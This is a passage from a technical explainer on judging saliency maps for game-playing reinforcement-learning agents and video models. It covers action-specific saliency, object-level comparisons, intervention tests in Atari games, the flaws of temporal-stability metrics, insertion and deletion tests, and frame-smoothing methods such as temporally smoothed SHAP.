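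The blurring method avoids this kind of switch because it adds up the changes in all the actions, but this also makes its maps depend only weakly on the output layer. Huber and colleagues found that replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference, so the blur itself did not cause the weak dependence.

Another method in the benchmark, SARFA, looks for evidence specific to the chosen action. It turns the scores into probabilities and measures how much altering part of the picture lowers the probability of that action, $\Delta p$. It also calculates $K$, which is 1 if the other actions keep the same proportions among themselves and falls towards 0 as those proportions change. The saliency is

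$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

In the earlier example, the agent scores left at 2.0, right at 1.0 and up at 0.5, so the probability of left is about 0.63. If hiding a ghost changes the scores to 1.0, 1.8 and 0.5, that probability falls to 0.26, $K$ is 0.94 and the ghost's saliency is 0.53. If hiding a pellet lowers only the score for up, from 0.5 to −0.9, left becomes more probable, so the pellet receives no positive saliency, whereas the blurring method had made it brighter than the ghost.

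Even for a fixed action, a map of its Q-value can change sharply because the whole situation has improved. If Pac-Man eats a power pill and every action's value rises by 30, choosing between them is no harder or easier than before. Huber and colleagues therefore tested the maps using both the Q-value and the action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the average over all actions. SARFA generally did best on advantage. None of the SARFA maps for Ms. Pac-Man that the team looked at highlighted the game score, while maps from all the other methods frequently did.

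### Keep the alteration the same

The benchmark compared five methods on agents playing Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, with 1,000 states from each game. Most of the maps passed the weight-scrambling test. LIME did well on two of three similarity measures but badly on the third, which compares edges. The team thinks this is probably because the superpixels depend on the picture, so their outlines remain even when the weights are random. A viewer who sees the same outlines could wrongly conclude that the agent's reasons have not changed.

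The results also depended heavily on how each method altered the picture. The table gives average scores for Ms. Pac-Man, using advantage, from the test that covers the picture with either black or random values, then uncovers the pixels in the order of the map's ranking. A higher score means the agent's preference for its chosen action returns sooner.

| Map | Hidden pixels black | Hidden pixels random |
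|---|---|---|
| SARFA with black circles | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blurred circles | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Randomly generated map | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Scores varied a lot between states, but each version of SARFA clearly did better in one column than in the other. The version with black circles did worse than a randomly generated map when random values covered the hidden pixels. Black circles remove objects from a Ms. Pac-Man screen, so this version shows whether an object's presence matters. Blurring comes closer to showing whether the object's exact appearance and position matter.

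Two maps are comparable only if they were made with the same method, settings and type of alteration. Running both frames again with another alteration is a useful check. If the highlight jumps with blurring but not with black circles, the agent may have become more sensitive to where the ghost is while relying on its presence as much as before.

### Follow the object

Suppose a highlighted ghost moves six pixels to the right between decisions. If the highlight is six pixels wide, the old and new patches don't overlap, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison would make the saliency maps look unrelated, even though the ghost may have received 40 per cent of the total saliency both times.

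The check is to add up the saliency on each object and compare the totals. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* groups saliency this way to follow how agents change during training. It leaves out pictures in which objects overlap, which would be a serious restriction in Ms. Pac-Man, where important moments often come when a ghost is on top of the player. Totals also favour large objects. Atrey and colleagues instead averaged the saliency in a box around each object.

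Where nobody has labelled the objects, software can estimate the motion and shift the earlier map to match before comparing. *World Consistency Score* (2025) aligns frames of AI-generated video this way to measure flicker in the picture itself. It also mentions a simpler test that uses scenes in which nothing should move, so any change counts as flicker. The simpler test is less reliable for an agent's explanations, because an agent with memory can have new reasons for its decision even when the picture hasn't changed.

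### Swap the memory or the earlier frames

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) warn that saliency methods were not designed for agents with memory and may not be informative when decisions unfold over many steps. They offer this as a general caution and do not test it experimentally.

A direct check is to run the agent on the later frame with its memory from the earlier one. If the resulting map looks like the earlier map, the change in memory caused the jump. If it looks like the later map, the new frame caused it. If it closely resembles neither, the frame and the memory probably acted together.

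An agent that takes in a stack of four frames uses the earlier frames as memory. Replacing them with frames from the previous decision can make objects appear to jump across the maze, which the agent would never see in normal play. Blurring a spot in each of the four frames separately is safer. This takes four times as many runs, but it shows which frame mattered.

### Change the game and watch the response

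If the jump remains after all these checks, the agent's reasons may have changed. A researcher can test this by intervening on the highlighted objects and measuring the effect on the decision. In the ghost and pellet example, the researcher would remove the ghost at both decisions, then put it back and remove the pellet at both. If removing the ghost narrows the gap between the best two actions by 1.5 at the first decision and by 0.1 at the second, the ghost really has lost influence. If the gap narrows by about 1.5 both times, the agent is still relying on the ghost and the map is misleading.

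In a frame from Super Mario Bros., a map made by Zuo and colleagues highlighted a dangerous plant, and removing the plant changed the agent's choice from moving left to jumping right. In the submarine game Seaquest, removing a highlighted shark made the agent stop firing. These are single examples, and any sudden change to the picture might alter the decision, so removing an object the map had not highlighted would have been a useful control.

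Atrey and colleagues looked at how often researchers make such tests. They found the 46 claims described earlier by searching 90 papers that cited work introducing four kinds of saliency map. In all 46, researchers treated the highlighted area as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Three claims had further support. One was supported by more maps from additional games, and the other two by interventions. In one intervention, researchers who suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions added a pellet beside its usual route, and the agent went past without eating it.

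Some of the other claims were impossible to test. One was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would disprove this. Atrey and colleagues recommend specifying in each claim the highlighted objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and the behaviour that should follow.

Their list also includes the single-frame switch into tunnelling that Greydanus and colleagues reported, with no experiment listed to test it. The evidence was a sudden change in the highlighting, which could have happened without an equally sudden change in the agent's strategy.

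#### Do agents aim at tunnels?

A tunnel is valuable in Breakout because a ball that gets through it can bounce along the top of the wall and destroy many bricks. Saliency maps often highlight the area around a tunnel, which seemed to confirm that agents learn to aim at it. If an agent recognises tunnels in general, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when someone moves it.

Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. Changing the game instead of the pixels produces a screen that could occur in play. Besides mirroring the wall, they slid its brick pattern sideways. The tunnel's highlighting became weaker when the pattern moved left and stronger when it moved right. The paddle had been on the right, which might have explained this, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The strength of the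 highlighting still depended on where the tunnel was.

This undermines the maps as evidence that the agent has a general idea of a tunnel. It doesn't show that agents never aim at tunnels, because the experiment measured the highlighting, not where the agent sent the ball, and used only one agent, which the team had trained. An agent might aim well at tunnels where it usually digs them and fail to recognise them elsewhere. Huber and colleagues also note that a failed prediction could mean either that the map was wrong or that people misread it.

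#### Steady maps can mislead too

The next experiment used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player moves along a grid of paths. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. To test whether the agent used the score, Atrey and colleagues altered it in four ways, including freezing it and replacing it with random numbers every few steps.

The agent earned less reward under every alteration, usually because it died sooner, but the highlighting on the score hardly changed. For object-level saliency maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. A map can therefore look stable while the agent's behaviour changes a lot, and checking only the moments when the highlighting jumps would miss this.

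In the last experiment, researchers who knew the game well had noticed while watching videos that enemies seemed to light up as they approached the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship for the five enemies. When the team moved enemies closer or farther away, no correlation for the object-based maps was stronger than 0.07 in either direction.

These interventions suit agents without memory. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes would work badly on agents with memory, since each change can affect what follows. Even without memory, if the agent receives four stacked frames, a researcher who deletes a ghost has to delete it from all four. Deleting it only from the newest frame would show the agent a ghost that vanishes in mid-chase.

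No intervention fully explains why an agent acted. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that Greydanus and colleagues could verify their maps only in the experiment where they had planted the cue themselves. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console in software so that researchers can apply gradient methods to a machine whose workings they know completely. They have shown that this is feasible, but not yet how well the methods work. Testing the methods this way would show whether they correctly explain the console, but researchers would still need experiments like those with the ghost and the tunnel to find an agent's reasons.

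| Cause of the jump | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The display | Redraw both maps on one scale, using only frames on which the agent decided | Keep the scale fixed or print each map's peak value |
| A noisy method | Rerun it on the identical frame, or add faint noise and record the agent's scores too | Use more samples, average several runs or change the method |
| A switch in the explained action | Map the same action at both decisions | Keep to one action or group actions with the same effect |
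| Movement of the same object | Compare the saliency on each object | Attach the highlighting to objects instead of screen positions |
| Earlier frames or memory | Run the later frame with the earlier memory, or map each stacked frame separately | Show the earlier moment that mattered |
| A change in the agent's reasons | Remove or move each object at both decisions and compare the responses | Keep the jump and draw the viewer's attention to it |

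## Measuring stability without rewarding empty explanations

Tracing a single jump to its cause can take several experiments, which is too slow for comparing explanation methods over hours of video. Researchers instead score temporal stability, which is how little an explanation changes from one step to the next by a stated measure. These scores are easy to compute, but a map can get a perfect score even if it contains no information about the model.

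### Five measures of change

*A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* applies three such measures to ultrasound videos of the heart. In the formulas, $H_t$ is the map for frame $t$ and $T$ is the number of frames.

Saliency consistency is the average correlation between each map and the next:

$$C = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathrm{corr}(H_t, H_{t+1})$$

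The correlation is 1 when both maps are bright and dark in the same places, about 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one tends to be bright where the other is dark.

Centroid motion follows the map's centre of mass, the point where the highlighting would balance if brightness were weight:

$$\mathbf{c}_t = \frac{\sum_{p} H_t(p)\,p}{\sum_{p} H_t(p)}, \qquad M = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert \mathbf{c}_{t+1}-\mathbf{c}_t\rVert$$

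Here $p$ runs over pixel positions, and a lower $M$ means more stability. The measure can miss large changes because one bright spot in the middle of the screen has the same centre of mass as two equal spots at opposite edges.

Temporal overlap keeps only the brightest 20 per cent of each map, a region $A_t$. It divides the area that two successive regions share by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_t = \frac{|A_t \cap A_{t+1}|}{|A_t \cup A_{t+1}|}$$

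Identical regions score 1. Two unrelated regions that each cover a fifth of the map score about 0.11 by chance, so 0.11 is a better baseline than zero.

The paper applied these measures to networks that outline the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. One network took a single frame as input, and the others combined five frames. The maps came from Grad-CAM, a gradient method that works on a network's coarse internal layers instead of on individual pixels. On 2,552 test samples with neighbouring frames, the final maps had an average correlation of 0.991 for the single-frame network and 0.997 for the five-frame one. Average overlap was higher for the single-frame network, at 0.996 compared with 0.906, so which network seems to have the steadier explanations depends on the measure.

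Stability scores also depend on the spacing of the frames. When the team compared frames ten apart instead of neighbouring ones, the single-frame network's correlation fell from 0.991 to 0.890. The network and the explanation method were the same, but the heart had more time to move. A stability score therefore means little unless the time between maps is reported with it.

Maps from deeper inside the five-frame network were far less stable, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.31 at two internal layers. The network is still processing or combining the frames at these layers, so some change is expected. The paper concludes that its measures can't distinguish instability in the maps from changes caused by the network's normal processing.

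Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Time to Focus*, compared 12 attribution methods on time series such as heart recordings and pen movements. They measured continuity as the mean absolute change between time steps:

$$\frac{1}{D(T-1)}\sum_{c=1}^{D}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}|a_{t+1,c}-a_{t,c}|$$

Here $a_{t,c}$ is the attribution given to channel $c$ of the signal at time $t$, and $D$ is the number of channels. The formula compares moments within one explanation of one decision, where some differences are expected. It works equally well for comparing the maps of an agent's successive decisions, where a difference may be flicker. Mercier and colleagues argue that continuous explanations are easier to understand, but they did not test this on people.

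Sengupta and colleagues turn the average change into a score between 0 and 1, called ERI-T:

$$\text{ERI-T} = \frac{1}{1+\bar{d}}, \qquad \bar{d} = \frac{d(E_1,E_2)+d(E_2,E_3)+\dots+d(E_{T-1},E_T)}{T-1}$$

$E_t$ is the explanation at time $t$, $d$ is any chosen distance between two explanations, and $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between consecutive explanations. A score of 1 means no change. ERI-T was tested on the paper's three sets of time series, but not on video.

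### A map that follows its object

Suppose the picture is a strip of four cells, and an object moves one cell to the right between two frames. The agent relies on the object both times, and the map moves with it:

$$H_1 = (0.8,\ 0.2,\ 0,\ 0), \qquad H_2 = (0,\ 0.8,\ 0.2,\ 0)$$

Each map averages 0.25. Subtracting that average leaves (0.55, −0.05, −0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.55, −0.05, −0.25). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives −0.09. Each map's squared entries add up to 0.43, so the correlation is −0.09 / 0.43, or about −0.21. By this score, the maps are less alike than two unrelated ones, even though the highlighting stayed on the object.

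If we first shift $H_1$ one cell to the right to follow the object's movement, it matches $H_2$ exactly and the correlation is 1. The other measures behave the same way. In the table, the single brightest cell represents the top 20 per cent.

| Measure | Original maps | After shifting the first map |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | −0.21 | 1 |
| Movement of the centre of mass | 1 cell | 0 |
| Overlap of the brightest cell | 0 | 1 |
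| Mean absolute change | 0.4 | 0 |
| ERI-T with straight-line distance | 0.50 | 1 |

All five raw scores penalise an explanation for following a moving object. ERI-T has a further problem when $d$ is the straight-line distance, because the score then depends on the maps' scale. Multiplying both maps by ten would lower it from 0.50 to 0.09, even though the relative weights of the cells would not change. Maps need a common scale before anyone compares their ERI-T scores.

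In a real video, different parts of the picture move differently, so one shift is not enough. Software can estimate the optical flow, which is how far and in which direction each pixel has moved since the previous frame, and move each value of the earlier map along with it. *Learning Blind Video Temporal Consistency* (2018), which is about removing flicker from edited videos, measures the difference that remains after this correction. For saliency maps, its formula becomes

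$$E_t = \frac{\sum_i M_i\,\big(H_{t+1,i}-\hat{H}_{t,i}\big)^2}{\sum_i M_i}$$

where $\hat{H}_t$ is the earlier map after the correction. $M_i$ is 1 if pixel $i$ is visible in both frames and 0 if something hides it in one of them.

The flow has to come from the video, not from the maps, because software that aligned two maps as closely as possible might shift the highlighting from a ghost onto a nearby pellet and report perfect stability.

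### Where motion correction fails

When one object covers another, the hidden pixels have no match in the other frame. The formula leaves them out, but they may be the ones that matter most, for instance when a ghost reaches the player in Ms. Pac-Man. If the omitted pixels held 60 per cent of the highlighting, the score would describe only the other 40 per cent, so researchers should report the omitted share alongside the score. Objects that leave the picture cause the same difficulty. For example, optical flow cannot follow the player out through a tunnel on one side of the maze and back in on the other.

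After a cut to a new shot, nothing in the picture has a true match in the previous frame, but the flow software will usually produce an answer anyway. *World Consistency Score* acknowledges that an intended abrupt change can raise its flicker penalty. Leaving out the pairs of frames that span a cut, and reporting how many there were, is safer.

A moving camera makes the flow harder to estimate, especially when nearby objects sweep past faster than distant ones. When the camera moves forward, objects also grow in the frame, so the corrected saliency maps can disagree even if the flow is perfect. If a pedestrian receives 40 per cent of the total saliency in both frames but covers twice the area in the second, each pixel's share is half as large, although the pedestrian's importance hasn't changed. Comparing each object's total saliency avoids this problem.

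Correcting for motion can also create differences when the maps are coarse. *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared ten methods of explaining video classifiers. Its Grad-CAM maps had 7 by 7 values for frames 112 pixels wide, so each value covered a 16-pixel square. An object can move six pixels without changing the map. Shifting the map by six pixels to correct for that motion would then make a stable explanation look unstable.

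### Perfect scores for empty maps

A method that ignores the model and always draws the same bright blob in the centre of the screen gets perfect stability scores. Successive maps have a correlation of 1, the centre of mass never moves, the overlap is 1, the mean absolute change is 0 and ERI-T is 1. Motion correction lowers the score only when something moves underneath the blob, so the score may stay perfect in a maze where most of the picture stands still.

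Sengupta and colleagues ran this test with a constant explanation, which scored 1.0 on ERI-T, while a gradient method scored 0.205. They also measured usefulness by how well a simple model could predict the outcome from only the inputs each explanation ranked highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the gradient method scored 0.87 and the constant explanation scored 0.

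In the main results, the random explainer changed less over time than Integrated Gradients, a widely used gradient method, on all three time-series datasets. On the electricity data, its average change was 0.006, compared with 0.949 for Integrated Gradients. A method that assigns importance at random should not be rated more reliable, so ERI-T alone is a poor basis for choosing between methods.

A score can also reward a map for highlighting more of the picture. Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa (2025), in *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences*, explained two networks that detect deepfakes. They describe their Temporal Consistency Score as a measure of whether regions stay highlighted over time, but the published formula never compares one frame with another:

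$$\mathrm{TCS} = \frac{|R_1|+|R_2|+\dots+|R_N|}{N\,P}$$

Here $|R_i|$ is the number of highlighted pixels in frame $i$, $N$ is the number of frames, and $P$ is the number of pixels in a frame. The formula gives the average share of the frame that is highlighted, so highlighting every pixel in every frame would give a score of 1.

On deepfakes, one network scored 0.86 and the other 0.43, and the paper treats the higher score as greater consistency. If the team used the formula as published, the higher score only means that the first network's maps covered twice as much of the picture. Two unrelated regions that each cover 86 per cent of a frame have an expected overlap of about 0.76 by chance, which is what the paper measured for that network. The other network's maps had an overlap of 0.82, far above the 0.27 expected by chance, so they are much better evidence of stability.

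A method that always picks the same frame is no more informative than one that always picks the same spot. *READ* reports that the method Layer-CAM gave the first frame the highest importance in 87 per cent of 300 clips, each 16 frames long. Chance would give about 6 per cent. The decisive moment is unlikely to come first that often.

One possible remedy is to compare the change in the maps with the change in the video. *Discriminative feature encoding for intrinsic image decomposition* (2022) does this for software that separates a picture's surface colours from its shading:

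$$\mathrm{TCM}_t = \exp\left(-\left|\frac{\lVert O_t-\mathrm{warp}(O_{t-1})\rVert^2}{\lVert V_t-\mathrm{warp}(V_{t-1})\rVert^2}-1\right|\right)$$

$O$ is the output, which here would be the saliency map, $V$ is the video, and "warp" means the motion correction described above. If the map never changes while the video does, the fraction is 0 and the score is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, instead of 1. But the highest score goes to maps that change exactly as much as the picture, and a faithful map need not do this. Falling leaves may change many pixels without affecting a car's decision, while a traffic light that does affect it changes only a few. The formula also divides by zero when the corrected video doesn't change.

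### Deletion and insertion tests

A stability score needs a separate test of faithfulness. The usual tests rank a clip's pixels by saliency and change them in that order. A deletion test starts with the whole clip and replaces the highest-ranked pixels first, often with the average colour of the training data. If the saliency map is faithful, the model's confidence in its original answer should fall quickly. An insertion test, which Huber and colleagues used on their Atari agents, starts with a blank clip and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so confidence should rise quickly.

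The score is the model's average confidence over the $L$ steps of the test:

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Phi_c\big(\tilde{X}^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $\tilde{X}^{(l)}$ is the altered clip after step $l$, and $\Phi_c$ is the probability the model gives to answer $c$. Suppose a model is 90 per cent sure that a clip shows tennis. If restoring the clip's pixels in four steps, in the order the map ranks them, gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the insertion score is 0.80. A random order might give 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which scores about 0.43. A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

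Moving objects complicate the tests because a patch that hides the same spot in every frame covers different things as the scene moves. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) addresses this with a perturbation method whose patch follows the optical flow. A deletion test could move its patch the same way.

*READ* subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score separately for the ranking of frames, the ranking of regions and both together. Different methods can do best on frames and on regions, which a single combined score would not show. On instructional videos, *READ*'s own method was better at identifying the important frames (0.298 against 0.253), while MambaLRP, a relevance propagation method, was better on regions (0.564 against 0.467).

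The paper also tested a fixed central map that used no information from the model. On clips of people handling objects, it scored 0.101 for regions, while a random map scored −0.031 and Layer-CAM scored 0.281. The central map probably benefited because people tend to film things in the middle of the picture. On the instructional videos, it scored 0.009. An explanation should therefore have to beat a central map on the same clips, since beating a random map may be too easy.

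### When the tests disagree

Li and colleagues ran several versions of these tests on two kinds of video classifier and found that the versions ranked the methods differently. Some rated random maps above established methods. In deletion tests, random maps did better than Grad-CAM because removing scattered pixels made the classifier's confidence collapse. In one example, the classifier was less confident about a clip missing a random fifth of its pixels than about the same clip missing Grad-CAM's top fifth, although a person could recognise the first more easily. Li and colleagues think that scattered holes act like an attack on the network. A fast drop in confidence may then show that the clip looks strange, whether or not the missing pixels were important.

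Insertion tests on kitchen videos also gave different rankings depending on whether they restored square patches or superpixels. For one of the two classifiers, Excitation Backprop ranked first of ten methods with patches, scoring 0.46. With superpixels it scored 0.44, ahead of only one method and tied with another. The gaps between methods were small, which is a reason not to rely heavily on such rankings.

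To judge the tests themselves, Li and colleagues assumed that established methods should beat random maps, and that a good test should rank the methods in much the same order on every clip. They combined the two assumptions in a reliability score:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{p<q} w_p w_q\,\rho(\mathbf{A}_p,\mathbf{A}_q)}{\sum_{p<q} w_p w_q}$$

$\mathbf{A}_p$ lists the test's scores for all methods on clip $p$, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the lists for two clips. The weight $w_p$ is the share of methods that beat a random map on clip $p$. If four of five methods do so on one clip and all five on another, the pair of clips has a weight of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

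Insertion tests were much more reliable than deletion tests by this score, so Li and colleagues used only insertion to compare methods. But even with the weights, the score can be perfect when most methods fail to beat a random map. If only one method in five beats a random map on each clip, and the ranking is always the same, every weight is 0.2, the weights cancel out, and $\alpha$ is 1. The share of methods that beat random maps should therefore appear separately.

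A test can give consistent results and still be biased. Li and colleagues observed that methods with smooth, continuous maps tended to do well on insertion, probably because these maps restore whole areas that the network can recognise. On clips where the label depends on movement, Grad-CAM scored highest with one classifier even though its maps hardly changed over time. The classifier may have relied on large, continuous areas, as Li and colleagues suggest, or the test may have favoured smooth maps.

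Smoothness may raise a map's score on both a stability measure and an insertion test. A useful control is to assign the method's own maps to the wrong moments of the video. These reassigned maps are just as smooth within each frame, so if they score nearly as well on insertion, little of the method's insertion score comes from identifying what mattered at each moment.

A smooth explanation can also be faithful. In the benchmark by Mercier and colleagues, the smoothest method on the pen-movement data was Dynamask, which learns a mask over the signal. With Dynamask, 55 per cent of the data had to be restored before the model gave its original answer 90 per cent of the time, compared with 12 to 34 per cent for the other methods. But the second-smoothest method, which hides parts of the signal in turn, needed 19 per cent.

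### When reasons change suddenly

Smoothness scores penalize any change in an explanation, or at least any change that motion doesn't account for. This is fair only if the model's reasons change gradually. Sengupta and colleagues assume this only for stable conditions, where explanations should vary smoothly, and they allow abrupt changes only when the underlying signal really changes.

Such moments are common in video, and a map that stays the same through one is more suspicious than a map that changes abruptly. When Ms. Pac-Man eats a power pill, the ghosts turn from threats into prey within one step, and an agent that understood this would immediately have new reasons for its actions. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a van should change an automated car's reasons just as quickly.

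Researchers can partly allow for this by grouping steps by how much the model's output changed and scoring each group separately. For an agent, the relevant output is the advantage of each action, not its raw Q-value. Jumps in the map are more likely to be flicker when the advantages hardly change. The grouping is imperfect because an agent can keep turning left for a new reason, which researchers can detect only through interventions such as removing the ghost.

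### What to report

A table of results for an invented method shows how to read the scores together. Stability here is the motion-corrected correlation, and an insertion score closer to 1 is better.

| Map | Stability, steady output | Stability, changing output | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method being tested | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Fixed central blob | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| The method's maps at the wrong moments | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
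| Random map | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The blob is by far the most stable, but its insertion score shows that it has little to do with the decision. The method's result is good despite its much lower average stability, because its maps stay steady while the output is steady and change when the output changes. The maps also lose much of their insertion score when moved to the wrong moments.

A reader also needs to know the time between maps, how the researchers scaled them, which output the maps explain, and how much of the highlighting the motion correction left out. For the insertion test, the researchers should report the filler colour and the size of the restored pieces, and repeat the test with at least one other colour and one other size.

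An average stability score can hide sudden jumps. If all hundred comparisons in one video have a correlation of 0.98, its average is the same as that of a video with 98 perfect correlations and two of zero, but a viewer would see two sharp jumps in the second. Reporting the lowest few scores, with their times in the video, would reveal these jumps. Step-by-step scores can also miss slow drift entirely, because a highlight that creeps across the screen changes very little at each step. *Learning Blind Video Temporal Consistency* addresses this problem in edited video by also comparing later frames with the first one, and researchers could do the same with saliency maps as long as the same objects remain in view.

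## Smoothing explanations across frames

Researchers can make explanations more consistent from frame to frame by averaging finished explanation maps, by requiring smoothness while optimizing each map, or by training the explainer on sequences instead of single frames. All three approaches can reduce flicker, but they can also hide a real change in what drives the model's decisions.

### Averaging finished maps

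The simplest smoother is the exponential average. If $E(t)$ is the explanation for decision $t$, the viewer sees $s(t)$ instead:

$$s(t) = a\,E(t) + (1-a)\,s(t-1)$$

The number $a$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the newest explanation. With $a = 0.3$, the newest map has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, the one before that 0.147, and so on.

If the noise in each map is independent of the noise in the others, the share of the noise variance that remains is the sum of the squared weights:

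$$a^2\left(1+(1-a)^2+(1-a)^4+\dots\right)=\frac{a}{2-a}$$

For $a = 0.3$ this is 0.3/1.7, or about 18 per cent. Noise that persists from one decision to the next is harder to remove. If the noise in neighbouring maps has a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each further step, the same average leaves about 63 per cent of the variance.

Smoothing makes the displayed explanation lag behind changes in what the agent relies on. Suppose an agent relies entirely on object A and then switches entirely to object B. With $a = 0.3$, B's share of the displayed explanation is 0.30 at the first decision after the switch, 0.51 at the second and 0.66 at the third. The first map therefore gives 70 per cent of the credit to A, which played no part in that decision. At 7.5 decisions a second, B's share does not pass 90 per cent until 0.8 seconds after the switch.

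Smoothing distorts brief reasons more. If the agent relies on B for one decision and then returns to A, B's share never exceeds 0.30, and it is still 0.21 at the next decision, when B no longer matters.

A different value of $a$ only exchanges one problem for the other:

| $a$ | Independent noise variance left | B's share at the first decision | First decision at which B leads |
|---|---|---|---|
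| 0.5 | 33% | 0.50 | 2nd |
| 0.3 | 18% | 0.30 | 2nd |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.10 | 7th |

Averaging pixel by pixel also leaves a trail behind anything that moves. If the agent relies steadily on a ghost that moves its own width between decisions, only 30 per cent of the highlighting is on the ghost and the rest is on places it has left. Averaging each object's total saliency avoids the trail, and so does correcting the earlier maps for motion. The average should also use the unscaled saliency values, or a nearly flat map will count as much as a strong one.

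The usual alternative for recordings is a centred window, which replaces each map with the plain average of that map and its neighbours on both sides. A window of five maps leaves 20 per cent of independent noise variance, about as much as the exponential average with $a = 0.3$. It lags less, but it lets later evidence affect earlier explanations. In the switch from A to B, the smoothed map for the last decision before the switch would give B a share of 0.40, although B had not yet influenced anything. A live display would also have to wait for two further decisions, or 0.27 seconds, before showing each map.

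### Temporally smoothed SHAP

Saleh and Tabatabaei (2026), in *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP*, tried a centred window on a system that detects falls. The system's input is the positions of 25 body joints in each of 100 frames. A small network with a memory classifies the sequence as a fall or another activity, such as sitting down. It was right 94.3 per cent of the time.

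SHAP, one of the sampling methods described earlier, divides the credit for an output among the inputs. It does so with a rule from game theory, where the problem is to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. The credit for input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\left[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\right]$$

$N$ is the full set of inputs, $S$ is a subset without $i$, and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ are available. The fraction makes the sum an average over every order in which the inputs could be added.

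In an invented example, a model estimates the probability of a fall from two inputs, the knee and the spine. The probability is 0.1 with neither input, 0.5 with the knee alone, 0.3 with the spine alone and 0.9 with both. The knee raises the probability by 0.4 if it is added first and by 0.6 if it is added second, so its credit is the average, 0.5. The spine raises it by 0.2 or 0.4, so its credit is 0.3. The two credits sum to 0.8, which is the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

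Saleh and Tabatabaei computed SHAP values for every joint in every frame and averaged each joint's values over a window of $2w+1$ frames. They call the result T-SHAP. They measured faithfulness with a deletion test that set the highest-ranked joint-frame pairs to zero. In their scoring, higher is better.

| Smoothing | Frames averaged | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain SHAP) | 1 | 0.89 |
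| $w = 1$ | 3 | 0.85 |
| $w = 2$ | 5 | 0.91 |
| $w = 3$ | 7 | 0.93 |

An exponential average scored 0.90 and Grad-CAM scored 0.82. The paper uses a five-frame window and describes seven frames as over-smoothed, because a long window can obscure short movements. This concern is reasonable, but no measurement in the paper shows the problem, and the seven-frame window had the highest faithfulness score. The paper also doesn't explain why light smoothing scored lower than no smoothing.

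The evidence on stability is even weaker. Saleh and Tabatabaei define a numerical measure, the average squared change between frames, but report the results only in words, as "medium" for plain SHAP and "high" for T-SHAP. Averaging would normally reduce frame-to-frame change, so the improvement is expected, but these labels don't show how large it is.

Smoothing may have raised the faithfulness score without identifying better evidence. It gives neighbouring frames of a joint similar ranks, so the test deletes longer runs of movement at once, and this alone could change the score.

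Smoothing keeps the total credit the same, except near the ends of the sequence, but it can give credit to frames that did not affect the decision. For example, if SHAP gives a knee 0.5 in one frame and zero in the two frames on each side, five-frame smoothing gives it 0.1 in all five. The paper maintains that smoothing preserves SHAP's theoretical properties because averaging is linear, but smoothing does not preserve the zero credit that SHAP gives to frames with no effect. Smoothing can also cancel real effects, since a joint that counts for a fall in one frame and equally against it in the next may average out to no influence.

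The explanation takes only 12 to 20 milliseconds, and smoothing adds about 0.7. The network classifies a complete sequence, so the later frames that the smoothing window needs are already available, and smoothing spreads the evidence for a single decision over time. With an agent, smoothing would mix the reasons for several decisions, which is harder to justify.

### Building smoothness into the search

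Averaging changes a map after the method has produced it, without checking whether the smoothed map still fits the model. A method can instead search for a map that is both smooth and sufficient for the model's answer. *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) does this for video classifiers with Spatio-Temporal Extremal Perturbation (STEP). Li, Wang and colleagues extended STEP in the 2021 comparison of video explanation methods described earlier.

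STEP looks for a small part of a clip that is enough for the classifier to give its answer. The candidate is a mask $M$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel in every frame. Where the mask is 1 the pixel stays sharp, and where it is 0 a blurred copy replaces it:

$$(M\otimes X)_t = M_t\odot X_t+(1-M_t)\odot(k*X_t)$$

Here $X_t$ is frame $t$ and $k*X_t$ is its blurred copy. Greydanus and colleagues mixed in a blur in much the same way, but they tried one spot at a time, while STEP adjusts the whole mask at once. STEP's search follows the gradient of $\Phi_c(M\otimes X)$, the classifier's probability for answer $c$ on the masked clip.

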